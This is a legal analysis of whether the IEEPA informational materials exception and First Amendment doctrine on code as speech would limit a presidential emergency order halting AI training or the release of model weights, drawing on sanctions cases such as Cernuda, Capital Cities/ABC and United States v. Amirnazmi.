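# Model weights and AI outputs under the informational materials exception and the code-as-speech cases: what an emergency halt order could reach

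## The emergency statute, its exception for information, and the possible targets of a halt

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the US president regulate or block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency. Most American sanctions programmes are based on it, and the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs them. One of the act's exceptions denies the president power over imports and exports of "information or informational materials". Lawyers call it the informational materials exception, or the Berman Amendment, after its sponsor, Congressman Howard Berman.

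AI models are an unusual case for this exception. A trained model consists largely of its weights, a very long file of numbers that determines how the model turns an input into an output. If a president used IEEPA to issue a halt order, stopping some or all training, release or operation of advanced models, a developer could argue that weights and outputs are information and that the exception bars the president from regulating them. It could also invoke the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, citing court decisions since the 1990s that treat computer source code as speech. The first argument rests on the statute and the second on the Constitution, and they fail in different circumstances.

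### From declared emergency to order

IEEPA grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Congress passed to control dealings with enemy powers in the First World War. In the 1930s Congress widened that act so that a president could declare an emergency in peacetime and control domestic as well as international transactions. Presidents used it freely. The Congressional Research Service, in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2022), lists seizures of foreign-held assets, export restrictions, rules against hoarding gold and a tariff on all imports. After committees found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years, Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 and IEEPA in 1977. The House Committee on International Relations (1977) said its bill would preserve the president's powers in declared wars and provide "somewhat narrower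 powers" in other emergencies. The powers Congress left out of IEEPA include the power to regulate purely domestic transactions, and that omission would be the first obstacle for a president who wanted to stop an American company from training an American model.

To use IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat", with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", to national security, foreign policy or the economy. He may then use the act's powers only to deal with that threat. He must consult Congress before using them where possible, report to it immediately on what he is doing and why, and report again at least every six months.

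The statute requires a foreign threat, and a president could plausibly point to spies who might steal a model or to a hostile state that might use one for attacks. A declaration resting only on the fear that a model built in California might escape its developers' control would fit the statute's words badly, because that threat has a domestic source. It is less clear whether a judge would strike the declaration down. In the tariff litigation that the Supreme Court decided as *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the government argued that courts may not review an emergency declaration at all, and the justices decided the case without ruling on that argument. Emergencies also tend to last. Chief Justice Roberts observed that dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain open, including the first, from the Iranian hostage crisis. Congress can end one only by a joint resolution, which the president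 may veto.

Section 1702 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential authorities*, sets out the emergency powers. Its main clause lets the president "investigate", "regulate", "direct and compel", and "prevent or prohibit", among other verbs, the acquisition, holding, use, transfer, importation and exportation of property, among other objects. In her opinion in the tariff case, Justice Kagan counted nine verbs and eleven objects, which combine into 99 actions a president may take. A separate clause covers foreign exchange, bank transfers in which a foreign party has an interest, and the import or export of currency and securities. Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and wilful violation is a crime.

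All 99 actions are subject to the same two requirements. The property must be "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", and the order must concern a person or property under American jurisdiction. For a company in San Francisco, the jurisdiction requirement is easy to meet, but the foreign-interest requirement is harder. If an American firm trains a model on its own chips, with its own money and data, for its own use, the foreign-interest requirement is not met. This is true even if the chips were made in Taiwan, because the manufacturer kept no interest in them after the sale.

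Most large AI developers raise money from foreign investors, sell to foreign customers and sometimes rent machines from foreign owners. The statute's phrase "any interest" is broad, though the interest must still be in particular property. A foreign fund that holds shares in an AI company has an interest in the shares, but under ordinary corporate law it does not own the company's computers. Government lawyers would have to argue that a stake in the firm is also an interest in the firm's property, or else limit the order to the investment.

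### The text of section 1702(b)(3)

Congress added the exception in 1988 and rewrote it in 1994. Under the current U.S. Code, the president's authority "does not include the authority to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" four kinds of activity. The third is importing "any information or informational materials" from any country or exporting them to any country. The exception applies whether the trade is "commercial or otherwise" and "regardless of format or medium of transmission".

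The exception covers only importation and exportation, while the president's listed powers also extend to holding, using and transferring property. If an American company has already downloaded a model released by a Chinese laboratory, an order against importing further copies would conflict directly with the exception. An order against using the copy already in the United States would regulate "use", which is listed among the powers but not in the exception. The company would argue that a ban on use is in effect a ban on importation, because nobody imports a file they are not allowed to open.

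That answer depends on the second feature, the words "directly or indirectly", which appear in the subsection's opening text and apply to all four exceptions. Their scope was a main point of dispute in the litigation over the 2020 TikTok and WeChat orders.

The third feature is the open-ended list of examples. Congress named publications, films, posters, phonograph records, photographs, microfilm, microfiche, tapes, compact disks, CD ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds, and introduced them with "including but not limited to". The list includes neither software nor anything resembling model weights. A developer would stress that it is only illustrative and that the 1994 version added CD ROMs, which in those years carried programs and databases as well as encyclopedias. A government lawyer would reply that every named item carries something for a person to read, watch or hear, and that the general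 words should be read in light of the examples. The 1994 change slightly favours the developer, because the 1988 text protected only the listed items and "other informational materials". The 1994 text also protects "any information", in any format, which suits a file that travels over a network and never takes physical form.

Two limits narrow the exception. OFAC has long read it to cover only works already finished when the transaction takes place, a reading known as the "fully created" rule. A second sentence in the exception also excludes certain exports that are "otherwise controlled" under export control law, and it identifies them by citing provisions that Congress has since repealed.

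The exceptions withhold authority only to "regulate or prohibit", two of the nine verbs in the powers clause. The government could therefore argue that it may still "investigate" an export of weights, or "direct and compel" a developer to do something before one. The same section lets the president demand records and sworn reports about any transaction the act covers. But a duty that a developer must meet before exporting looks very much like indirect regulation of the export. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting in the tariff case, also read the exceptions broadly, as exempting whole categories of goods from the tariffs he thought the statute allowed. An order that demanded only information about a model, and left the developer free to export it, would have a better chance in court than one that imposed such a duty.

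The neighbouring exception for personal communications protects postal, telephone and similar messages only where they involve no "transfer of anything of value", so a paid conversation with an AI system would have trouble qualifying. A seller of AI services would instead rely on the exception for information, which has no such condition.

### What a halt could stop

Developers train a model by feeding a network of adjustable numbers enormous quantities of text, images or other data, comparing its output with what it should have produced, and adjusting each number slightly to reduce the error. For the largest models, thousands of specialised chips repeat this process for weeks or months. The final numbers are the model's weights. They cost a lot to produce but are easy to copy. Anyone who has the file and suitable machines can run the model or train it further for their own purposes.

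The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights file, and anyone may download it. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file on its own servers and sells hosted access. A customer sends a question or instruction over the network, the provider's machines run the model, and only the answer is sent back. These answers, which may be prose, pictures or computer code, are the model's outputs. A customer in Paris who uses a closed model running in Oregon imports outputs into France but never receives the weights.

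A halt order could therefore aim at four things.

- **Computing power and training runs.** The order would forbid runs above some size, or cut off the chips, data centres and rented machines that they need.
- **Weights.** It would forbid developers to publish, sell, send abroad or bring in the file itself.
- **Hosted access.** It would leave the weights where they are and forbid the provider to serve some or all customers.
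- **Published research.** It would forbid papers, training code or data sets that show others how to build such models.

IEEPA and its exception apply unevenly to these targets, because foreign involvement often triggers both. When a developer posts weights for anyone to download, foreigners receive them, which gives the president an opening to act under the statute. It also makes the posting an export, to which the exception may apply. When a developer trains a model at home and shares it with nobody, there is no export for the exception to protect, and the president has no power under IEEPA unless a foreign party holds an interest in the property. Purely domestic training may thus fall outside both the power and the exception, and the exception would not protect it if the government acted under another law.

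The president's legal position is strongest between these cases, where a foreign interest exists but the thing he restricts is not information. For example, a foreign company might rent ten thousand chips in a Texas data centre, or a foreign state fund might lend money for a new one. An order could block either transaction without mentioning a file or a text, since contracts for machine time and loans are ordinary subjects of sanctions. The tenant might argue that the lease is only its means of importing data and exporting weights. This argument again relies on the word "indirectly" in the exception, but stretches it further, to cover the equipment used to make the information.

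### Learning Resources v. Trump and new uses of the statute

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He used the first to impose duties of 25 per cent on most Canadian and Mexican imports and 10 per cent on most Chinese imports, and the second to impose duties of at least 10 per cent on imports from every trading partner. He relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the statute's list of powers.

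Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority on this point, gave several reasons why "regulate" does not include taxing. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. IEEPA also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would make the act partly unconstitutional. If "regulate" were as broad as the dissenters thought, the other eight verbs listed with it would be "wasted ink". Each verb, in his account, authorises a distinct way of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". The majority expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

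For a halt order, the ruling's immediate implication favours the president, because a halt is a prohibition and "prohibit" is on the act's list. The majority gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the act allows, and Justice Kagan mentioned quotas and quarantines. Justice Kavanaugh complained in dissent that, on the Court's reading, a president could stop every import from China but could not charge one dollar on any of them. A ban on foreign purchases of AI chips or on leases by foreign laboratories is clearly among the 99 actions. A levy meant to slow down large training runs with a foreign customer would not be, because the Court found that the act does not grant the power to raise revenue.

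The description of domestic actors "engaged in foreign commerce" helps the president less. It confirms that IEEPA can bind Americans on American soil, but it ties that power to their foreign dealings. An order addressed to every large training run in the country, regardless of who pays for it or uses the result, would go beyond that description. The Supreme Court also contrasted IEEPA with a trade statute that lets the president take such action "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports, noting that IEEPA has no such language.

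In *The Gorsuch-Kagan Tariffs Exchange*, the law professor Vladeck builds on this contrast by pointing out that in the disputes over pandemic evictions, vaccination rules and student debt, Congress had given officials authority to decide what was necessary, whereas IEEPA gives the president a closed list of powers. If Vladeck is right, a president cannot defend a domestic halt by arguing that a foreign danger leaves no other remedy. He has to show that the statute lists both the action he is taking and the kind of thing he is acting on, and that there is a foreign interest in it.

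A halt's size would raise a further difficulty. Roberts, joined only by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires a president who claims an extraordinary power to point to clear authorisation from Congress. He rejected an exception for emergency statutes. Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary, but her own approach includes considering whether Congress has ever delegated such a power before or would be likely to. A nationwide stop to a large industry would be open to serious challenge under either approach. The three dissenters would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs at all. Roberts also relied heavily on taxation being a power of Congress, and he left aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". IEEPA has been used routinely to freeze foreign property since 1977. A halt confined to foreign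 parties' dealings would therefore probably survive this part of the ruling, but the closer a halt came to a general ban on training, the weaker its legal basis would be.

The government's reason for the order may also matter. Evans (2026), in *Trade, Tariffs, Sanctions and Security*, proposes that judges defer heavily to trade restraints meant to keep strategic advantages from adversaries, and much less to those meant to reduce weaknesses in domestic industry. An order to keep weights from a rival army fits the first category, but an order to stop a model because the model itself may be dangerous fits neither, and the proposal gives judges little guidance on it.

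### A missing power and a constitutional defence

If a court decides that model weights are information and that sending them abroad is exportation, the informational materials exception leaves the president no power to stop the transfer, unless one of the exception's limits applies. The act lets the government show a judge classified evidence in private, but even strong evidence that the model is dangerous would not help, because the dispute is about what kind of thing is being sent abroad. Congress made the exception apply in emergencies as well as in ordinary times.

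A court hearing a First Amendment defence asks how seriously the order burdens speech and whether the government's reasons, including the danger it cites, justify the burden. The government can win if its reasons are strong enough. The defence applies to any law, including the export controls that the Commerce Department administers under a separate statute, and to wholly domestic orders, where IEEPA's exception is irrelevant. Congress cannot repeal the defence. However, the Supreme Court held in a 2020 case about conditions on foreign aid that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the claim usually has to come from an American speaker or recipient. The exception has no such restriction, since it depends on the material and its movement. Judges usually prefer to decide a case on a statute where they can, which gives a developer reason to plead the exception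 first.

How closely a court examines the government's reasons depends on the type of rule. Courts apply strict scrutiny to rules that target speech because of its content. The government must show that such a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most rules fail. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to rules that have some other purpose and burden speech incidentally. Such a rule stands if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts speech no more than that interest requires, and many rules pass. In the classic case, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card in protest. A ban on papers that explain a training method, imposed because readers could learn from them, looks like the first type of rule. A limit on the electricity or chips that any one computing run may use looks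 like the second, if it burdens speech at all.

A prior restraint is a government ban or licence requirement that applies before something is published, rather than a punishment afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are invalid. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government cited national security. Licensing schemes for speech are also suspect because an official can suppress a work by delaying a decision on the application. The Court therefore required a quick decision and prompt access to a judge in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. If releasing weights is speech, an order that forbade anyone to release them without a federal licence would be a prior restraint.

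These tests apply only if there is speech, which the law separates from conduct differently than everyday usage does. Conduct can count as expression when the actor means to convey a message that onlookers are likely to understand, as with a flag hung upside down. Using words to carry out an illegal act does not make the act protected speech, so two firms that fix prices by letter have no First Amendment defence. Computer code has elements of both speech and conduct, because a programmer can read it as an explanation and a machine can execute it. Courts have been readiest to allow regulation of functional code, meaning code considered for what it makes a machine do. Model weights have little expressive content, since nobody can read a few hundred billion numbers and learn much from them directly, although researchers do study them and publish what they find.

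A halt on computing power would raise the speech question one step earlier, because it would restrict the tools people use to make speech. Two older Supreme Court decisions support opposite answers. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983) the Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that fell on a handful of newspapers, because a special burden on the materials of publishing is a burden on the press. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) it let New York close a bookshop where prostitution took place, because the closure law had nothing to do with books. A government defending a cap on training runs would cite *Arcara* and argue that it is closing a hazardous site. The developer would cite *Minneapolis Star* and argue that the government singled out this kind of computing because of the content the finished model can produce.

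## Paintings, live broadcasts and edited manuscripts: the first disputes over the exception

Before 1988 an American needed the Treasury's permission to import a book or a film from an embargoed country. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida described the Cuban rules in *Cernuda v. Heavey* (1989). An importer who meant to sell Cuban books, records or posters had to file reports and pay into a blocked account, from which the Cuban seller could not draw. An importer with an educational purpose needed approval from the Librarian of Congress or the National Science Foundation. Courts accepted such limits. In 1968 a federal appeals court in New York upheld rules on importing books from China and North Vietnam, reasoning that the government wanted to keep dollars from hostile states and that any effect on readers was incidental.

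In its 1987 report on what became the Berman Amendment, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs cited a principle that the American Bar Association had approved two years earlier: the government should not prohibit imports of ideas and information whose circulation the First Amendment protects. The committee thought the principle applied "with equal force" to exports. But it also described the measure as codifying current practice under the embargoes of Nicaragua and Libya. Those embargoes exempted printed matter, films and recordings, and did not address broadcasting contracts. Congress enacted the exception in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 without defining "informational materials". The act added the same words to IEEPA and to the Trading with the Enemy Act, which still governs the Cuban embargo.

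OFAC defined "informational materials" in February 1989, less than six months after the act passed. It limited the term to information "recorded in tangible form", excluded telecommunications transmissions, and refused to exempt dealings in works not yet "fully created and in existence". It did allow, for example, a Cuban company to send the master copy of a film to an American distributor, who could pay for the right to copy and show it.

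### Cernuda's paintings

Ramon Cernuda, an officer of the Cuban Museum in Miami, dealt in paintings by Cuban artists, some of whom still lived on the island. Many in the city regarded such sales as support for Fidel Castro. A bomb exploded at the museum in May 1988, and one buyer publicly burned a painting from a museum auction. A year later customs agents searched Cernuda's home and office and took about 200 paintings. He had bought none of them from anyone in Cuba, and his sellers included a Belgian diplomat and an American official who had served in Havana.

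The government argued that Congress had not exempted everything the First Amendment protects, and that an original painting is aesthetic and conveys no information. In reply, Judge Ryskamp cited Picasso's *Guernica* and the protesters' placards, which read "Art, Yes! Propaganda, No!". He wrote that even skewed information is information. He accepted that OFAC's readings of the statute deserve great deference but found this one unreasonable, because OFAC had explained only why paintings are not "publications", which Cernuda had never claimed they were. He held that Congress wrote the exception to keep the embargo law from conflicting with the First Amendment, and he ordered customs to return the paintings.

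A developer of AI models could use this reasoning in two ways. First, Ryskamp treated the statutory list as a set of examples and asked whether the First Amendment protects the unlisted thing. Under that approach, model weights would qualify largely if they are speech, and a developer who lost the constitutional argument would probably lose the statutory one too. Second, he rejected the government's claim that it could police resale inside the United States to stop a domestic market from forming. He wrote that if the paintings were informational materials, the government could not regulate their exhibition or auction. An American company forbidden to use a foreign model it had already downloaded would cite that passage. But the passage comes from a single trial judge, who did not discuss the difference between importing a thing and using it afterwards.

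Arguments based on the word "indirectly" have had less success. Daniel Walsh, who published political posters, asked OFAC for a licence to travel to Cuba to choose and buy some. When OFAC refused, he argued that forbidding the trip indirectly regulated importing them. According to the legal commentary in the Palestine Poster Project's *Information Wants to Be Free*, OFAC replied that the exception covered only transactions directly incident to physical importation, which did not include travel. A federal appeals court accepted OFAC's reading in 1991.

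### Live rights to the Pan American Games

The television network ABC agreed to pay $8.7 million for exclusive live rights to the 1991 Pan American Games in Havana. The Mexico-based organisation that sold the rights was to pass $6.5 million of this to the Cuban host. OFAC refused a licence because of the size of the payment to Cuba. It said ABC could instead pay into a blocked account, cover the games as non-exclusive news without paying royalties, or import videotapes afterwards if it had not funded their production.

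ABC sued and lost in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Capital Cities/ABC, Inc. v. Brady* (1990). Its best argument was that the distinction between finished and unfinished works did nothing to keep money from Cuba, since OFAC allowed royalties on a tape of the games but not on the live broadcast. Judge Sprizzo did not really answer this. He found "informational materials" ambiguous, because "materials" can mean physical objects or data, and so deferred to OFAC under the *Chevron* doctrine, which then required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. He thought the First Amendment less demanding in foreign affairs than at home, so he asked only whether the government had a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason" for the distinction. He found it rational to think that payments like ABC's could help a hostile government more than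 payments for things already made, but gave no example. The most likely explanation is that a buyer who commissions a work supplies money and often skills for making it, while a buyer of a finished work comes after someone else has paid to make it.

Milligan's *Another Inning in Cuban-United States Relations* (1991) records that the Treasury settled with ABC after winning the case, and ABC televised parts of the games. By then Cuba had given up its fee. The Los Angeles Times' *Pan-Am Games* (1991) reported that ABC and CNN would pay only for services and equipment. So Americans could watch the games on television while OFAC kept most of the money out of Cuba, which was roughly what OFAC had offered at the start.

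### The 1994 amendment and the rule that survived it

Congress rewrote the exception in 1994, in a section headed "Free Trade in Ideas". The text, reprinted in *Legislative History Berman Amendment*, added artworks and news wire feeds to the list of examples, which confirmed Cernuda's position. The new words on format and medium removed the basis for OFAC's exclusion of telecommunications. Congress also made a non-binding declaration that the president "should not restrict" travel or exchanges for informational purposes.

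The amendment does not mention unfinished works. The House and Senate negotiators complained in their report that the Treasury had read the 1988 text more narrowly than Congress intended, but they said the new wording addressed only some of those readings, such as limits on the type of information or the medium. OFAC kept its rule on unfinished works. An editor's note to *Capital Cities/ABC, Inc. v. Brady* in a collection of sanctions materials suggests that OFAC might still refuse ABC's deal today.

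The version for Iran, which FindLaw prints, withholds the exemption from three kinds of dealing:

- transactions related to materials "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions";
- "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of materials;
- marketing and business consulting services.

Under OFAC's examples of the rule, an American may not pay an advance for a work still to be written, or provide services to produce or help create a work. Prepaid subscriptions to widely circulated periodicals are allowed, even though future issues do not yet exist. The Justice Department repeats the rule in the eCFR's *Information or informational materials*, a 2025 definition that is otherwise narrower than OFAC's.

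### Editing manuscripts from Iran

The ban on enhancement caused the next dispute. IEEE, a professional society of engineers that publishes many scientific journals, has members and authors in Iran. IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Free Press Ruling* recounts that in 2001 a bank flagged a transaction between the society and an Iranian institution, and IEEE began asking OFAC what it could do. OFAC replied on 30 September 2003, and Suber (2003), who followed academic publishing, obtained the letter and published its central passage. OFAC wrote that Americans who reordered an Iranian author's sentences, corrected the grammar or replaced "inappropriate words" before publication might produce an enhanced product, and therefore needed a licence.

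A journal could print an Iranian paper with its mistakes but could not correct them. Berman called this position "patently absurd" in *Letter from Rep. Berman to Richard Newcomb, Director of OFAC* (2004). He argued that the exception covered editing because editing was part of publishing, and that the regulations underlying the ruling were themselves inconsistent with the law. Berman had sponsored the exception, but a judge might still give his opinion little weight. Sprizzo had already dismissed a letter from him supporting ABC because Berman wrote it after the dispute began.

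OFAC (2004) retreated in a letter of 2 April, accepting that peer review was exempt because reviewers point out problems and the author decides what to do about them. Neither the reviewers nor the editors were "substituting their own work product for that of the author". OFAC also treated copy editing as exempt because it was "intrinsically related to and necessary for" publication, like translation, subtitling and dubbing. But if an American scholar and an author in a sanctioned country worked together so closely that the result was co-authorship "or the equivalent thereof", OFAC still considered the American to be exporting a prohibited service.

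A senior OFAC official said the ruling would apply to other publishers in IEEE's position, according to Physics Today's *US Government Backs Off from Imposing Restrictions on Publishers*. But the writers' organisation PEN America objected in *First Amendment problems remain in wake of latest OFAC pronouncement* that publishers who worked differently from IEEE might still need a licence or risk prosecution, and that the remaining ban on collaboration was particularly troubling. Book editors often work closely with their authors. Publishers' associations denied that OFAC had any authority to regulate the right to publish, according to Publishers Weekly's *AAP Challenges U.S. on Restricted Nations Statute* (2004).

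OFAC relaxed its position further in July, when it told a newspaper's lawyers that editors could cut, translate and correct opinion articles from sanctioned countries (OFAC, 2004). The lawyers had also asked about "substantive edits" to make an article more cohesive or argumentative. OFAC allowed those too, reasoning that changes that help the newspaper's readers and meet its editorial standards are not substantive alterations. That is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of the words. In practice, OFAC seems to have begun judging edits by whose purposes they served rather than by how much they changed the article.

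Publishers and PEN sued in New York that September. Soon afterwards the Iranian lawyer Shirin Ebadi, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize the year before, also sued so that she could publish her memoirs in the United States. In December OFAC issued a general licence, a standing permission that nobody has to apply for. It allowed Americans to commission, pay advances for, co-write, substantially edit and market written publications from Iran, Cuba and Sudan, though not for those countries' governments. It did not cover individualised or customised services beyond what publishing ordinarily needs. The suits ended without a ruling on whether the "fully created" rule is valid. OFAC kept the power to forbid what it had permitted, because it can withdraw a general licence at any time, though it cannot withdraw the exception itself.

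### Whether the rule fits the statute

The first argument for the rule is that Congress protected importing and exporting information, which has to exist before anyone can move it across a border. Paying someone to write a report is a purchase of labour. Without some such rule, an American engineering firm could design a refinery for an embargoed government and claim the exception because it delivered the design as drawings. Consultants, accountants and architects could make much the same claim, and the ban on exporting services would then mean very little. Congress also knew of the rule when it amended the statute in 1994, four years after ABC's defeat, and left it in place.

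But the statute forbids indirect as well as direct regulation, and a ban on commissioning books effectively stops their import. News wire feeds, which Congress added in 1994, are a serious difficulty for OFAC because a newspaper signs a contract for a feed before any of the stories exist. Read strictly, the rule would exclude an item that Congress named. The exemption for periodical subscriptions looks like an attempt to avoid that result, but nothing in the statute distinguishes a magazine subscription from an advance on a novel. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the principle the House committee endorsed in 1987, since the First Amendment protects writing a book as well as selling it.

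OFAC's position was easier to defend before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In 2011, a federal appeals court relied on *Chevron* when it applied the rule to software sold to Iran. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give weight to a reading that an agency adopted early and has held ever since, as OFAC has here. A judge would probably keep some distinction between information and made-to-order services, because the refinery example is hard for the other side to answer. The rule is more vulnerable where OFAC uses it against advances for books or against live broadcasts, whose content cannot exist when the parties sign.

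### Models made to order

Under OFAC's rule, the exception does not cover custom training for a foreign client. Suppose a bank in an embargoed country pays an American laboratory to train a model. No weights exist when they sign the contract, so the bank is buying months of engineering work, and the exception does not apply even if the finished file would count as information. If the laboratory had trained the same model at its own expense and then sold the bank a copy, the file would have been "fully created" and the laboratory could at least invoke the exception. The custom-training contract may also give the bank a property interest in the model, which would supply the foreign interest that IEEPA requires.

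Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular use, raises the question of enhancement. OFAC's 2004 letters suggest where it might draw the line:

- A foreign client downloads the weights and does its own fine-tuning, with general written advice from the developer. This resembles peer review, since the client decides what to change.
- The developer's engineers take the client's data, run the training and hand back an altered model. This looks like co-authorship, and OFAC would call it an export of services.
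- The developer converts the file to another format, or stores its numbers less precisely so that the model runs on smaller machines. A developer would compare this to copy editing or dubbing, and the comparison is fair if the model's behaviour barely changes.
- An American company adapts a foreign laboratory's published model for its own American users. The July letter to the newspaper's lawyers is the closest precedent, and it favours the company.

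The general licence would not protect the engineers in the second case, because it covers written publications but not customised services. A president would need an order covering the client or its country to stop such work, but the informational materials exception would probably not block that order.

The case is harder when a foreign buyer appears in the middle of a training run. Developers save checkpoints during training, each a complete copy of the current weights, and a late checkpoint is often a usable model. The developer could call it a finished work, while the government could call it a draft. The developer would have the stronger argument if the contract covered only an existing checkpoint, but not if the buyer was also paying for further training.

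## United States v. Amirnazmi: software sold to Iran

The leading appellate decision on the "fully created" rule, *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), came from a criminal case about a computer program, which makes it the nearest precedent for a trained AI model. The defendant, Ali Amirnazmi, was a chemical engineer with American and Iranian citizenship who wanted, in Judge Scirica's words, to turn Iran into "a global chemical powerhouse".

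### The sales and the trial

Amirnazmi founded a Pennsylvania company, TranTech Consultants, in 1981. Its main product was ChemPlan, a program used by large American manufacturers such as Dow. Part of ChemPlan was a database that broke chemical processes down into their components and combined public information with Amirnazmi's own analysis. The rest was a planning tool that calculated what a product would cost to make and whether a project was feasible. Users could change the inputs to reflect, for example, a shift in the market.

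In August 1997, two years after President Clinton imposed a trade embargo on Iran, the state-owned National Petrochemical Company of Iran agreed to pay $64,000 for a ChemPlan subscription. Amirnazmi had the money sent to a European bank account and flew to Iran to demonstrate the program. The company bought an $18,000 update the next year. In 2000 he bought the company a standard American software package, BoxScore, and shipped it through Germany. For several years he tried unsuccessfully to interest the company in a customised ChemPlan. Business revived after he met President Ahmadinejad in New York in 2006. According to the Justice Department's original indictment, *United States of America v. Ali Amirnazmi*, a new licence worth at least $270,000 a year followed in May 2008. He also signed preliminary agreements for chemical plants and a joint venture in Iran.

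A grand jury indicted Amirnazmi that July, and prosecutors later added bank fraud charges. The trial jury convicted him on ten counts: four under IEEPA, three of lying to officials and three of bank fraud. It acquitted him of acting as an illegal agent of Iran and of one further IEEPA charge. Prosecutors sought an eight-year prison term. Judge Cynthia Rufe sentenced him to four years, followed by five years of supervised release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chesco man gets 4-year sentence for deals with Iran* (2010). In May 2011 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the convictions and the sentence.

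Amirnazmi's broadest argument on appeal was that Congress had given the president too much power to create crimes. The judges answered that IEEPA "meaningfully constrains" the president, and they counted the statute's exceptions among the constraints. A developer could use that reasoning to oppose a narrow reading of the exceptions, because narrower exceptions constrain the president less. The judges also held that an emergency does not lapse when Congress neglects its duty to meet every six months and consider ending it. They relied heavily on Congress's repeated support for the Iran sanctions, including a 2010 statute that wrote the export ban into law. Scirica acknowledged that in other emergencies the position of Congress might be "less robustly documented". A halt on AI development would begin without a record of congressional support.

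### Whether a dynamic program is finished

Amirnazmi invoked the informational materials exception against two counts, both for ChemPlan deals. He argued that the program conveyed prices and scientific facts, so the president had no power to ban its sale. The two sides had agreed at trial that the jury would decide whether the exception applied, and that the government had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it did not. If courts took the same approach in prosecutions for breaking a halt order, that burden would help developers.

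The jury found Amirnazmi guilty but did not say whether it thought ChemPlan was not informational material at all or only that it was not "fully created". An appeals court upholds such a verdict if the evidence supports either theory. The Third Circuit assumed, without deciding, that software can be informational material, and upheld the verdict because there was enough evidence that ChemPlan was not fully created.

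That assumption had some support in OFAC's Iran regulations, which referred to software that "meets the definition" of informational materials and so implied that some software does. But Scirica noted that OFAC had consistently treated software differently from other informational materials, and that the same regulations denied the exemption to software subject to the Commerce Department's export rules. The judges also treated the shipment of BoxScore as plain evidence of a conspiracy, although BoxScore was a mass-produced, finished product and so had a better claim than ChemPlan if software can qualify. Amirnazmi seems not to have argued that the exception covered BoxScore.

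Roman Storm raised the question again in 2024. He co-founded Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments, and faced charges that included sanctions violations. According to DLA Piper (2024), Storm argued that the service's code and user interface were informational materials. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case and did not accept that the government was prosecuting him "merely for writing code", Blockworks reported in *Judge denies motion to dismiss case against Tornado Cash founder*.

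The evidence that ChemPlan was unfinished came largely from Amirnazmi's own sales pitches. He had advertised a "dynamic tool" for generating what-if scenarios and had offered several times to adapt the program to the Iranian company's needs. A TranTech technician testified that each package was "specifically tailored to the end user", and there was testimony that users could enter their own data to produce customised reports.

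This evidence supports two different claims. If TranTech built each copy to order, the copy the Iranians paid for did not exist when they signed, and the case fits the words of OFAC's rule. The claim that a program is never fully created because its results depend on what the user types is much harder to defend. A pocket calculator is a finished object even before anyone uses it to multiply 37 by 52. The trial judge relied on both kinds of evidence, and Scirica did not separate them. *Court Upholds Iranian Trade Sanctions* (2011), a summary written at the time, emphasised the user's inputs, describing a tool that could project demand "under variables selected by the end user".

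Scirica wrote that OFAC may not regulate "prefabricated or mass-produced" materials but may regulate materials made to suit a particular buyer. Under that test, the user's inputs are irrelevant unless they show that the seller made the product to order. A footnote helps the government, though. It cites a February 2003 letter in which OFAC exempted access to a database whose search function "does no more than search and sort" exempt information. In another letter that December, OFAC distinguished basic information from services that go beyond passing on existing information. Scirica thought that products such as ChemPlan would probably fall outside the exception on that basis. A program that calculates new answers does more than search and sort, even if no one has customised it.

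### Deference and fair warning

Amirnazmi also argued that OFAC could not narrow an exception that Congress had written to limit the executive. Under *Chevron*, the court had to decide only whether OFAC's reading was permissible. It found the reading permissible, mainly because Congress had left the rule alone when it rewrote the exception in 1994. Judges may infer approval when Congress knows of an agency's reading and amends other parts of the statute. The inference is fairly weak here because the negotiators complained that OFAC read the exception too narrowly.

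Scirica also thought the rule made sense. He reasoned that Congress cared most about the circulation of existing works, and that this concern does not extend to works nobody would produce without money from a buyer in an embargoed country. He added that the rule balanced the exchange of information against the need to deny material support to hostile governments.

The Third Circuit did not decide whether the First Amendment protected ChemPlan. Amirnazmi compared the program to drug price advertisements and scientific writing, both of which can have constitutional protection, but only to support his reading of the exception. He told the judges that he was not making a free speech challenge.

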